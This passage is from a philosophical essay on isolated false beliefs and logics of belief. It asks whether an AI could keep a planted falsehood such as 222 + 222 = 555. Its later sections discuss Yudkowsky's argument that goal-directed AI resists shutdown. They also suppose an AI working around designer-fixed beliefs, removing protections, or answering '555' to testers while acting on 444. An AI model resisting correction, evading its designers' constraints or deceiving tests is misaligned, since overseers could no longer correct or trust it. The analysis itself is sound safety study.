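Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, thinks that appealing to fragments only redescribes the puzzle. He imagines a man called Magellan who has beliefs like Lewis's about the streets of his town. Magellan sometimes gives directions that assume two streets are parallel, and sometimes gives directions that assume they aren't. If he uses the belief that they are parallel today, that is supposed to be because the fragment containing it is active. But as far as Norby can see, all it means for a fragment to be active is that its beliefs are guiding the person. If so, we have explained only that Magellan acts on the belief when he is disposed to act on it.

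We could add the conditions that psychologists have found to affect recall, such as how recently someone last recalled the memory, how often they have rehearsed it, and what cues are around them. Norby replies that those conditions would then explain everything the fragments were meant to explain, so we could drop the fragments. He also doubts that fragments match any real division of memory. The brain seems to have one system for facts about animals and another for facts about tools, but a picture of an octopus can bring back facts about octopuses without bringing back facts about spiders, even though both are in the animal system.

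The best reply is probably that fragments group situations together, and that a grouping can be wrong. Elga and Rayo agree that a table with a separate row for every question would be a useless list of reflexes. They ask for rows narrow enough to capture what the agent does but broad enough to describe it systematically. The two rows for the gravity model cover thousands of problems that nobody has yet set. If the model turned out to use the inverse cube law for satellites and the inverse square law for tides, the table would be false. A redescription of what we had already seen couldn't be proved false by new cases. Norby is still right that the table doesn't explain why the model has those two rows and not others.

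Separate stores could explain more, because they should affect where new information goes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum discuss an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues, who had people memorise twenty everyday objects from a blue basket and later learn a second set laid out on a table. Before the second set, the experimenters took some participants back to the original room and asked what they remembered of the first task. These people later listed many of the second set's objects as belonging to the first, but didn't make the opposite mistake. The others learned the second set in a new room with a new experimenter, and mixed up the sets much less. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the reminder reopened the store for the first set, so the new objects went into it. The idea of a store at least explains why the mistakes went in one direction, though Norby could say that this is ordinary memory research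 with a new label.

Norby has another objection, which is more troublesome for research on AI. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. For a few minutes I act as if the tooth were gold, though I don't believe it. So acting on a claim in some circumstances can't be enough for believing it.

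Elga and Rayo don't treat a single row as sufficient for belief, so they can say that one polite conversation is too little to count as belief. That doesn't help much with a language model that role-plays in nearly every conversation, because its pretence could fill as many rows as a belief would. To tell pretence from belief, we would need to know more than which information guides the model in which situations.

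### Old theories in educated minds

Psychologists have looked for divided beliefs in competent people by studying what happens to childhood theories after a scientific education. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 American undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects, including fractions, germs, astronomy and evolution. Scientific and childhood theories agreed on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagreed on the rest, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which a young child would reject.

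If students had replaced their old theories, they should have found the two kinds of statement about equally easy. In fact they were less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects:

| Subject | Correct when the theories agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 seconds |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 seconds |
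| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 seconds |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 0.56 seconds |

They were also slower on average in every subject, and the difference was statistically significant in eight, or in nine when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. A student who knew that 1/13 is greater than 1/30 still took longer to say so than to say that 12/13 is greater than 1/13. Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger version in 2012 that showed the same pattern. They tested 150 students for it, according to Scientific American.

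One reason for caution is that the statements, though matched for length and sentence structure, may not have been equally familiar. Some of the conflicting statements, such as "Fire is composed of matter" (which the study counts as false), also seem hard for reasons unrelated to childhood theories. And students who did no better than chance on evolution may never have accepted the scientific theory. In that case, their mistaken theory would be the only one they held, and there would be no conflicting belief to isolate it from.

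The delays are evidence against isolation in the students who did learn the science. A childhood theory that was inactive during a science question shouldn't slow down the answer. These students seem to have had both theories active and to have needed time to choose between them.

In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) tested whether context could keep a naive theory from becoming active. They gave 100 undergraduates statements about life and matter, such as "air has weight". Between statements, some students saw scientific images, such as force diagrams, and others saw everyday images, such as barbells. If the scientific images kept the naive theory inactive, students should have become both faster and more accurate. If both theories were still active and the images only helped students answer from the scientific one, accuracy should have improved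 without much change in speed. Students who saw the scientific images were more accurate than those who saw the everyday ones, but no faster. In a second study, 138 students took a lesson that refuted common misconceptions, and again accuracy improved but speed didn't.

Experts show the delay too. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite earlier work in which biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. Shtulman and Young caution that the statements in such tests may have little to do with a scientist's speciality, since a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may rarely think about whether plants are alive.

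It would be odd to say that those professors believe plants aren't alive. The old idea slows their answers, but nothing suggests they draw conclusions from it, so it may be closer to what Stich called a subdoxastic state, which is stored information that falls short of belief. If it is a belief, it is a problem for the merging theory, because the two ideas have apparently been active together many times over a career and both remain.

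### Retracted stories, delusions and bicycles

People often keep relying on a false story even when they remember that it was withdrawn. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert that Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe, people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in the room where the fire started, and the sixth said that they hadn't. Ten minutes after the last message, the researchers asked questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Ninety percent of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas somewhere in their answers. One explained that "oil fires are hard to put out". Over 90% also recalled the correction when asked about it.

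Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these people believed both the story and the correction, and that the type of question determined which one they used. The story was partly isolated from evidence, because people remembered the correction but it often didn't affect their answers. But the story wasn't isolated from inference. People used it to explain the smoke, the heat and the speed of the fire, and on average about half of their ten scored inferences were consistent with it. A simpler explanation is that the correction removed the only cause mentioned without supplying another, so people still used that cause, perhaps more as a guess than as a belief.

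Delusions look like better candidates, since some patients have a single bizarre belief and reason fairly normally about other subjects. In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. Some of these patients never search for the missing spouse or call the police, and carry on living with the supposed impostor. Some philosophers infer that these patients don't really believe what they say. Others reply that they do, but that the belief has few connections to their plans, or that illness has weakened their motivation to act. Other patients question the supposed impostor, work out how he could know so much about the family, and occasionally attack him, so their delusion affects a large part of their thinking.

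It is easier to show that delusions resist evidence than that they are isolated from it. Reassurance from relatives and doctors usually fails. But many patients can discuss the objections, and some agree that their story sounds incredible, so the evidence has reached them in some form. As with the model that considered 350°F and still chose 450°F, it isn't clear whether the belief is isolated from the evidence or the person is weighing the evidence badly.

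Cycling may provide the clearest example of an isolated false belief in a competent person. Elga and Rayo point out that to turn a bicycle right, you typically start by steering left. Every competent cyclist does this, but most will tell you the opposite if you ask how to turn. The false belief can last through decades of cycling because they don't use it to steer. It still affects what they say, and it could mislead a beginner who took their explanation literally. But a cyclist who never has to explain turning, or design a machine that does it, may never have a chance to discover the mistake.

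## Can logic describe someone who believes the impossible?

A cyclist who thinks she turns right by steering right is wrong, but she would be correct if bicycles worked differently. No change in how the world works could make 222 + 222 equal 555. The usual logics of belief describe people by the circumstances in which their beliefs would be true, so they can easily describe the cyclist but fail for someone who believes the false sum.

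### The standard model of belief

These logics use possible worlds. A possible world is a consistent way things could be, in which every claim is either true or false. In the standard model, an agent believes a claim if and only if it is true in every world the agent considers possible.

Suppose an AI believes that cakes bake at 450°F. The model represents this with a set of worlds, and cakes bake at 450°F in all of them. It is raining in Princeton in some of these worlds and dry in others, so the AI has no opinion about the rain. The AI is wrong about cakes, so the actual world isn't in the set, but the AI's beliefs are consistent and it can be right about almost everything else.

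The model becomes unrealistic when we ask what else the agent believes. Suppose it believes p, and q follows logically from p. Then:

1. p is true in every world the agent considers possible.
2. Possible worlds obey the laws of logic, so q is true wherever p is true.
3. So q is true in every world the agent considers possible, which means the agent believes q.

This argument works however long the proof from p to q is. Logical truths hold in every possible world, so the agent believes all of them too. Philosophers call this result logical omniscience, and no real reasoner has it. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, give the example of Andrew Wiles. Before he proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he could be certain of the axioms of arithmetic without being certain of the theorem.

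Logical omniscience rules out isolation from inference, even for the belief about cakes. If the AI also believes that ovens running at 450°F need replacing every five years, it must believe that a bakery that bakes only cakes needs to replace its ovens every five years. The standard model can't describe an agent that has all the relevant information but fails to connect it.

The false sum causes a worse problem. The equation 222 + 222 = 555 is false in every possible world, so an agent that believes it considers no worlds possible. Any claim is true in every member of an empty set, just as everyone in an empty room speaks Latvian. The agent therefore believes that cakes bake at 450°F, that they don't, and everything else. We could avoid this by requiring every agent to consider at least one world possible, but then no agent could believe the false sum.

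Ordinary proofs reach the same result. Suppose someone accepts both that 222 + 222 = 444 and that it doesn't. From the first claim, they can infer that either 222 + 222 = 444 or the moon is hollow. The second claim rules out the first option, so the moon is hollow. The same steps would prove any other claim, which logicians call explosion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* explains, a theory in which every sentence is provable is useless for calculation.

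### Adding impossible worlds

Jaakko Hintikka, who developed the standard model in the 1960s, accepted that people aren't logically omniscient. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka, 1989), first published in 1975, he defended the approach by adding worlds that look possible to a limited reasoner but contain hidden contradictions. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, a mathematician could take seriously a world in which it was false. The definition of belief stays the same, but some of the worlds an agent considers possible may now be impossible.

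Veikko Rantala turned this into a formal system. At a possible world, the truth of "it is raining and windy" depends on the truth of its two parts, but at one of Rantala's impossible worlds, we can stipulate directly which sentences are true. Graham Priest calls worlds "open worlds" if the truth of each sentence is independent of the truth of every other.

With worlds like these, we can describe an agent that believes the false sum without believing everything. Suppose a world is just a list of the sentences true in it, and the agent considers only two worlds possible:

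| Sentence | On list 1? | On list 2? | Does the agent believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 + 222 = 555 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 221 + 223 = 444 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 222 + 222 = 221 + 223 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 444 = 555 | No | No | No |
| Cakes bake at 350°F | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is raining in Princeton | Yes | No | No |

The agent believes the three equations, which entail that 444 = 555. But it doesn't believe that 444 = 555, because that sentence isn't on either list. It is right about cakes and undecided about the rain. If we added "444 is not equal to 555" to both lists, the agent would actively reject a consequence of its own beliefs.

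This exactly describes a belief isolated from inference, but we isolated it just by leaving a sentence off two lists. We could just as easily have left off any other sentence, for example to describe an agent that believes it is raining and windy but doesn't believe it is windy.

### Why we can't just exclude the silly worlds

In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper want to model agents who are logically competent without being logically omniscient. They count an agent as competent if it can immediately say yes when asked about a trivial consequence of its beliefs. They imagine someone in fragile health who sees heavy snow outside and believes that if it is snowing heavily, she should wear a winter jacket. We expect her to put on the jacket only because we assume she can draw the conclusion that she should. A model that counts any list of sentences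 as a world gives us no reason to expect her to do so.

It would help if we could keep the subtle impossibilities and exclude the obvious ones. David Lewis wrote to Priest that he found himself reasoning about "subtly impossible situations" and rejecting any that led to blatant impossibilities. But he said he didn't understand how to distinguish the two.

In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), Bjerring proved that this distinction can't be drawn if worlds are complete, meaning that each world contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. He calls a world blatantly impossible if we can derive an explicit contradiction from it with at most one application of a basic rule of inference, and he shows that every complete impossible world is blatantly impossible. So if we exclude the blatantly impossible worlds, only possible ones remain, and the agent is omniscient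 again.

For example, a complete world that contains the three equations from the table and the negation of "444 = 555" must also contain either the false sum "221 + 223 = 555" or its negation.

- If it contains "221 + 223 = 555", then 221 + 223 equals both 444 and 555. One substitution gives 444 = 555, which contradicts the negation on the list.
- If it contains the negation, we can start from 222 + 222 = 555 and replace 222 + 222 with 221 + 223. One substitution gives 221 + 223 = 555, which again contradicts the list.

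A longer proof wouldn't make the contradiction any less obvious. The world would have to contain each line of the proof or its negation. Since it contains the premises but not the conclusion, there must be a first line that it leaves out, and that line follows in one step from lines it contains.

Bjerring's proof is for propositional logic, the logic of words such as "not" and "if". He shows that a complete but inconsistent list of sentences must treat "not" or "if" wrongly somewhere. For example, it might contain "A", "if A then B" and "not B", from which a contradiction follows in one step. He thinks similar results are likely for stronger logics, but doesn't prove them.

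The same problem arises without possible worlds. If an agent believes everything that follows in one step from its beliefs, it also believes everything that follows from those conclusions, and so on to the end of every proof. Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, concludes that anyone who isn't omniscient must fail to know some trivial consequence of what they know, which he calls an epistemic oversight. The same is true of belief. So if a language model misses an obvious consequence of a false belief, that doesn't by itself show that the belief is specially isolated, because any limited reasoner also misses some obvious consequences of its true beliefs.

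### Weaker logics and incomplete worlds

Some logicians let impossible worlds obey a weaker logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an arithmetic, due to Robert Meyer, that treats numbers as the same if they differ by a multiple of two. In it, 0 = 2 is true and so is its negation, but not every sentence is true. If we instead treat numbers as the same when they differ by a multiple of 111, then 222 + 222 = 555 is true, as is the correct sum, while 1 + 1 = 3 is false and not also true. The error doesn't make every sentence true, but it isn't isolated either, because it affects every pair of numbers 111 apart.

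Bjerring and Skipper object that an agent in such a model would still believe every consequence of its beliefs in the weaker logic. They also point out that a limited reasoner needn't use an unusual logic. A program that generates proofs may follow the classical rules perfectly and fall short of omniscience only because it runs out of time or memory.

Another option is to give up complete worlds. The lists in our table are incomplete, since they contain neither "444 = 555" nor its negation, so Bjerring's theorem doesn't apply to them. Bjerring considers this the most promising option, but he isn't sure how incomplete a world can be. A competent reasoner wouldn't take seriously a world in which it is raining and windy but there is no fact about whether it is windy. He suspects similar problems will return if we exclude worlds like that.

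### Jago's vague boundary

Jago accepts incomplete worlds and argues that we can never say exactly where an oversight occurs. He compares the problem to the sorites paradox, which concerns words with no clear boundary. A party guest who takes three sweets from a box isn't greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can name the smallest number that makes a guest greedy. Similarly, someone may clearly know the premises of a long proof and clearly not know its conclusion, though we can't point to the step where their knowledge ends.

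To build this into a model, Jago ranks worlds by the length of the shortest proof that they are contradictory. Openly contradictory worlds rank lowest, and worlds whose contradictions take longer to prove rank as more plausible. The rank at which an agent can take a world seriously is vague, like the height at which a person counts as tall. In the resulting models, an agent never determinately fails to know a trivial consequence of something it determinately knows.

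Bjerring and Skipper's counterexample is a simple machine that believes p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃", and so on, and can apply only one rule, once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂. Since the machine isn't omniscient, it must be missing a trivial consequence, so we know it doesn't believe p₂.

Jago might reply that the machine does believe p₂, because he treats readiness to agree when asked as a good sign of belief. But then the same problem seems to arise for p₃, which would be a trivial consequence of the machine's beliefs even though the machine can't reach it from its stored premises in one step. Jago's account is more plausible for people, whose abilities have no such sharp limit.

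### Belief after some steps of reasoning

Bjerring and Skipper's own solution is to model reasoning as a change in what the agent believes. A competent agent might not believe a trivial consequence of its beliefs until someone asks about it. The question prompts the agent to infer the consequence and so come to believe it.

Bp means "the agent believes p", and ⟨n⟩Bp means "the agent believes p after some n steps of reasoning". To evaluate ⟨n⟩Bp, we consider each world the agent hasn't ruled out. A possible world stays as it is, because it already contains all its consequences. We may replace an impossible world with a larger one that adds only sentences provable from the original in at most n steps. ⟨n⟩Bp is true if some choice of replacements puts p in every world.

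Bjerring and Skipper prove that if an agent believes some premises, and q follows from them in n steps, then the agent can come to believe q through n steps of reasoning, which they write as ⟨n⟩Bq. For example, if an agent needs one step to reach p and two steps to reach "if p then q", it can reach q with one more, for a total of four. They call a consequence trivial for an agent if the agent can easily perform the number of steps needed to reach it, so the same inference can be trivial for a logician and difficult for a first-year student.

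For the agent in our table, if we count each substitution as one step, the model gives:

- B(222 + 222 = 555)
- ⟨1⟩B(221 + 223 = 555)
- ⟨2⟩B(444 = 555)

The agent doesn't believe that 444 = 555, but it is only two steps away from believing it. This suggests measuring a false belief's isolation from inference by counting the steps between it and the nearest conclusion that the agent would recognise as absurd. The isolation here is fragile, since the agent only has to ask itself the right question to break it.

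The model doesn't specify what the agent should do when it reaches the absurd conclusion. Bjerring and Skipper note that we can give the agent a rule that lets it infer anything from a contradiction, or rules that don't. The agent can't drop the false sum in either case, because each replacement world keeps every sentence of the original. Their logic can therefore describe an error spreading through an agent's beliefs, but not the agent noticing and correcting it.

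### Separate frames of mind

We could use several sets of possible worlds instead of allowing impossible ones. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. In the paper's logic of local reasoning, each frame of mind is a non-empty set of possible worlds, and an agent believes a claim if it is true in every world of at least one frame.

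Suppose one frame contains only worlds where Nassau Street runs east–west, and another contains only worlds where it doesn't. Like Lewis, the agent then believes each claim but not the two together, because no possible world makes both true. In symbols, Bp and B(not p) can both hold, but B(p and not p) can't, so the contradiction doesn't commit the agent to believing everything.

Fagin and Halpern also define implicit belief, which is roughly what the agent would believe if it pooled its frames. The two frames about Nassau Street have no worlds in common, so pooling them leaves an empty set, and the agent implicitly believes everything. Lewis avoided this by changing his mind about the street, but the logic of local reasoning has no step for revising a belief.

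This logic can describe a model that uses one law of gravity for solving problems and another for marking homework, because gravity could have followed an inverse cube law. But it can't describe someone who believes that 222 + 222 = 555, because every frame must contain at least one possible world, and the sum is false in all of them.

### Believing that a sentence is true

Robert Stalnaker suggests a way around this. He holds that when people seem ignorant of mathematics, they are really ignorant about what mathematical sentences express. The sentence "222 + 222 = 555" could have been true, because the numerals could have had different meanings. So a person could believe the sentence is true without considering any impossible world. Stalnaker combines this idea with fragments to explain why people don't notice everything their beliefs imply.

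Bjerring and Tang accept both ideas for the sake of argument and show that each fragment is still omniscient about whatever it contains. Suppose one fragment includes these beliefs:

- The sentences "222 + 222 = 555", "221 + 223 = 444" and "222 + 222 = 221 + 223" are true.
- Whenever two equations of the form "a = b" and "a = c" are true, "b = c" is true as well.

If the agent also recognises which sentences have these forms, the sentence "444 = 555" is true in every possible world that fits the fragment, so the agent believes that the sentence is true. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence that follows from these beliefs, however long the proof.

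Stalnaker's defenders could say that the agent keeps these beliefs in different fragments. But Jago points out that someone can write all the premises of a proof on one page, consider them together, and still not see what follows. Bjerring and Tang add that if a mind can be divided finely enough to separate a rule from the sentences it applies to, we have no reason to expect it to make even simple inferences. A person could believe "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" without concluding that there are many fountains in Rome.

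Someone might reply that the agent knows the rule in general but doesn't recognise a particular case of it, as often happens with complicated formulas. But the agent in Bjerring and Tang's argument understands the sentences involved, so it isn't clear what would stop it from recognising their form. We also can't simply deny that ordinary agents know general rules, since first-year logic students learn them without becoming omniscient.

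Elga and Rayo, who describe agents with access tables, could reply that a row requires the agent to respect only the obvious connections between sentences that are salient to it. If "444 = 555" isn't salient, the agent needn't conclude it. Bjerring and Tang find it hard to believe that a conclusion could fail to be salient when it only rearranges parts that are. For example, if an agent is attending to two sentences, S₁ and S₂, and to the rule for joining sentences with "and", they think it would be strange for "S₁ and S₂" to be salient to the agent but not "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)".

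Elga and Rayo's standard of competence may also be too demanding. Egan says in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"* (2021) that everyone he knows would fail it, including some sophisticated logicians, and suggests that competence might be better treated as a matter of degree.

Bjerring and Tang seem right to object that fragments made of possible worlds can't explain how a falsehood could be isolated from other beliefs in its own fragment. If an agent keeps the false sum, the correct sum and the rule for substitution in mind together and still doesn't conclude that 444 = 555, we need a different explanation, such as a limit on how many steps of reasoning it takes.

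### Letting only some conclusions through

A capable agent can't keep its fragments completely separate, because it often needs the results of one line of thought in another. *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (Brown and Priest, 2004) describes a way to reason from inconsistent information by dividing it into consistent chunks and letting only certain kinds of conclusion pass, or "permeate", from one chunk to another.

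Their main example is the early calculus. To find how fast x² changes as x changes, mathematicians in Newton's time increased x by a tiny amount h and reasoned roughly like this:

1. The increase in x² is (x + h)² − x², which equals 2xh + h².
2. Divide by h to get the rate of change, 2x + h. This requires h not to be zero.
3. Treat h as zero, leaving 2x.

The answer is correct, but h can't be both zero and not zero. Anyone who put both assumptions into one ordinary proof could derive anything. In Brown and Priest's reconstruction, the reasoner takes the first two steps in one chunk, which contains the assumption that h isn't zero. Only the formula for the rate of change, 2x + h, then passes to a second chunk, in which h is zero, so neither chunk contains a contradiction.

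We could filter the false sum in the same way. Suppose an AI uses 222 + 222 = 555 when it writes invoices, but passes only the final totals to the chunk it uses for accounts. The accounts chunk never receives the false equation, so the AI can't use it there to conclude that 222 = 333. This keeps a contradiction out of the accounts, but they still include a bill for £555 that should have been for £444. To isolate the error fully, the filter would have to block every total that depended on the false sum, and the AI would need a way to identify those totals.

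Critics doubt that chunk and permeate is a complete account of good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that if you believe a conclusion because of several premises, you should be willing to believe all of them together. On this view, the method describes how people discover results but doesn't justify them. Heyninck and Heeffer, in *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, find conceptual and technical shortcomings in Brown and Priest's reconstruction. But they show that a reconstruction that weakens only the logic of "not" makes every sentence provable, so some way of dividing up the premises may well be necessary.

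Early calculus is also an unusually favourable case, because a consistent theory gives the same answers. In non-standard analysis, which treats infinitely small quantities rigorously, mathematicians take the "standard part" of 2x + h, which is 2x, instead of setting h to zero. The early mathematicians' contradictory assumptions were therefore close to a correct method, whereas 222 + 222 = 555 is not.

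Later physicists also worked with an inconsistent idea, the Dirac delta function. It is zero everywhere except at a single point, yet the area under it is one. Mortensen, Priest and Benham apply chunk and permeate to it, and note that it took 30 years to find a rigorous replacement, Laurent Schwartz's considerably more complicated theory of distributions. Very capable people can evidently work with a contradiction for decades, though here they knew something was wrong and some were looking for a fix.

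None of these logics explains what would keep a false belief isolated. The agent in our table never concludes that 444 = 555 because we left the sentence off both lists, and the filter between two chunks stays in place because a logician put it there. These logics let us describe an agent with an isolated false belief without having to say that it believes everything, but they don't show that the belief would stay isolated once the agent started working on new problems.

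## Would general reasoning expose the falsehood?

An agent may never notice that a belief is absurd, even when noticing would take only two steps of reasoning. Yudkowsky thinks a capable AI would notice. In *AGI Ruin*, his list for MIRI, he imagines a system that has trained on so many arithmetic problems that its machinery reflects their "common coherent core". Someone then tries to make it say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. Yudkowsky thinks this might work on problems like the ones in training but is "incredibly likely to break" on very different problems, if the system can solve those at all.

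Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that have found a general method for addition, not ones that have memorised their sums. He compares this to driving, where any method that can drive a red car can also drive a blue one. A method that gets 221 + 223 right will also give 444 for 222 + 222, so anyone who wants the system to answer 555 has to work against the method.

In the passage, Yudkowsky is mainly discussing how to make a powerful AI safe. One approach is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so it needs no supervision. He thinks this is far too complicated to get right on the first attempt. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it even if its goals are wrong. But an AI can't achieve most goals if someone turns it off. In his words, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". So the reasoning that makes an AI good at achieving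 goals also gives it a reason to resist being turned off, much as the rules of addition give it a reason to answer 444. He reports that he and his colleagues tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown.

Yudkowsky thinks people could solve this with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he expects them to have neither.

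The analogy is inexact because the false sum contradicts the rest of arithmetic, whereas an AI that prefers to accept correction needn't contradict itself. Observations can also correct false beliefs in a way that they can't correct goals. But the analogy can support Yudkowsky's conclusion only if he is right about the sum.

### What the false sum does to arithmetic

The damage depends on which rules of arithmetic the AI keeps. Suppose it keeps all of them, including the ones that give 222 + 222 = 444. Then it can reason as follows:

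1. 222 + 222 equals both 444 and 555, so 444 = 555.
2. Subtract 444 from both sides: 0 = 111.
3. Divide both sides by 111: 0 = 1.
4. Multiply both sides by any number x: 0 = x.

This false belief implies that every price, distance and oven temperature is zero. Ordinary arithmetic also implies that 0 and 1 are different, so the AI's beliefs contradict each other.

The AI could avoid the contradiction by stopping at the second line and accepting that 111 = 0. It would then be using an arithmetic in which numbers that differ by 111 count as equal. The false sum is true in that arithmetic, but only because 222 and 555 are both multiples of 111, which reduces the sum to 0 + 0 = 0.

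Treating numbers that differ by 111 as equal saves one sum but breaks most others. For example, 60 + 60 = 9, because 120 is 111 more than 9. An AI using this arithmetic could still say that two £60 mixers cost £120, but it would have no reason to prefer that answer to £9. It would also have to accept that a £222 oven is free. Division no longer works properly either. Since 3 × 37 = 111, two nonzero numbers now multiply to give zero, and the AI can't always divide by 3 or by 37.

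The last option is to make 222 + 222 a genuine exception. Let ⊕ be an operation that gives the same answers as ordinary addition for every other pair of numbers, but gives 555 for 222 ⊕ 222. This is perfectly consistent, because nothing forces ⊕ to obey all the rules of addition. One rule that it breaks is associativity, which is the rule that the grouping of a sum doesn't affect the total:

- (222 ⊕ 222) ⊕ 1 = 555 ⊕ 1 = 556
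- 222 ⊕ (222 ⊕ 1) = 222 ⊕ 223 = 445

The AI's total for two £222 ovens and a £1 sponge is therefore either £556 or £445, depending on which items it adds first.

This version is the closest to an isolated false belief, since only one entry in the addition table is wrong. But someone has to decide whether the exception also covers "two hundred and twenty-two plus two hundred and twenty-two", 2 × 222, or 1,222 + 1,222, and whether Alice and Bob have 555 apples between them if they have 222 each. People who add on paper work one column at a time, so they never add 222 and 222 in a single step. An AI that added this way would have to check for that pair before it started.

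When an AI applies a falsehood to more questions, the falsehood looks more like a belief and less like a reflex, but the AI will also encounter its consequences more often.

### What a capable AI might do about it

People discussing Yudkowsky's example online have suggested several ways the false sum could fail. The most obvious is that the AI learns from experience. Suppose it manages a warehouse and combines two pallets of 222 bricks each. It expects 555 bricks but counts 444. An AI that generally corrects its mistakes will try to correct this one, so its designers would need to protect the false sum from that process. They would also need to keep the AI from removing that protection, because it might notice that one belief never changes however often it fails, and treat that as a fault to repair.

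The AI might instead keep the false sum and conclude that somebody has stolen 111 bricks. It would then also have a false belief about a theft at the warehouse, so the arithmetic error would no longer be isolated.

Evidence of this kind may be slow to arrive. An AI that added random pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 would meet 222 + 222 about once in a million sums, because there are a million such ordered pairs. A busy accounting system would meet it fairly soon, but an AI that mostly wrote poetry might never do so.

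An AI could also find the error without counting anything. It knows that 111 + 111 = 222 and that four 111s make 444, so it might wonder how two 222s could make 555. Or it might calculate 223 + 223 in two ways and get 446 by adding the numbers directly but 557 by adding 2 to 555. Capable reasoners look for general principles and check their beliefs against them, which is one of the main ways they find mistakes. To keep believing the false sum, the AI would have to avoid the particular checks that would expose it.

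Another possibility is that the AI leaves the false sum alone and works around it. Suppose its designers have somehow fixed the answer to 222 + 222. It can multiply both numbers by four, add them, and divide the result by four:

- 222 × 4 = 888
- 888 + 888 = 1,776
- 1,776 ÷ 4 = 444

Because 222 isn't a multiple of four, this method never triggers the exception, and it gives the right answer to every sum. The AI could adopt it just because it prefers methods that work, without any wish to defy its designers. If its designers blocked this method too, it could add 221 and 223 instead. This part of the analogy seems the most worrying for corrigibility, because a designer who blocks one argument for avoiding shutdown may leave many equivalent ones available.

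Finally, the AI might learn to say "555" while planning with 444. It could decide that people treat this question as a test of memory and want a particular answer. That belief would be true and fit with everything else it knew. The AI would pass any test of the sum alone and still order the right number of bricks. If training rewards answering "555" to the direct question and performing well everywhere else, training should favour this behaviour over a sincere mistake, which would get the same reward on the question but lead to worse performance at the warehouse.

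A model could say one thing and do another without pretending. It might sincerely hold a false belief but use it only when people ask about it, and use an accurate method for everything else, like a cyclist who turns correctly but gives the wrong account of how she does it. The false belief would then survive, but mainly because the model didn't rely on it for anything else.

All of these suggestions assume that the AI learned the false sum and could unlearn it. Some researchers have instead proposed designs meant to keep a false assumption fixed.

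### How much do different skills share?

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker if an AI's abilities are less unified than he thinks. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of his list, rejects the comparison with red and blue cars, at least in the sense that matters for current systems. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training environments for particular kinds of work, such as software development, and models then improve at that work much faster than at everything else. Other skills improve somewhat, but too little to support Yudkowsky's point, according to the review.

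Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the review appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought a company could push one skill slightly ahead of the others, but not far ahead. In his view, a model trained only on a narrow set of maths problems would eventually stop improving even at maths, because it would learn the quirks of those problems instead of how to do mathematics. Other commenters thought that more maths training was still the best way to improve at maths, and Habryka agreed that this was true for now. They had no figures for how much training on one kind of work improves performance on others, and the companies that could measure this rarely publish the results.

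If skills share little, a model could become much better at programming while keeping a false belief about cakes. The false sum would be harder to isolate, because programming, baking and accounting all use addition. So if the review's point is correct, a specialised falsehood is easier to isolate than one in a subject that most other subjects use.

The review also questions what Yudkowsky concludes about corrigibility. When someone changes a current AI agent's instructions halfway through a long task, it generally follows the new ones without resisting. One commenter replied that it was too early to tell, because these systems weren't yet very coherent and more coherent ones might be harder to correct. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky, who was writing about systems that generalise far beyond their training. But it makes his prediction hard to test, since his defenders can always say that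 a cooperative model isn't coherent enough to count.

### Logical induction

A precise account of a reasoner that corrects its own mathematical mistakes would make these arguments easier to judge. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives one. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it finds proofs. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A ticket for a claim pays £1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so if the reasoner gives "222 + 222 = 555" a probability of 90%, it will buy or sell tickets for that claim at 90p.

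Garrabrant and colleagues then imagine traders who look for mistakes in the prices. A trader can use any strategy a computer could carry out reasonably quickly. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the reasoner has found a proof that 222 + 222 isn't 555, but leaves the price at 90p. A trader can sell the reasoner one ticket a day, knowing that none will pay out. If this continued forever, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor must eventually lower the price towards zero. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this happens for every claim that can be disproved, and that the reasoner's probabilities are consistent with each other in the limit. They also showed that a computer program could in principle reason this way, although theirs is far too slow to use.

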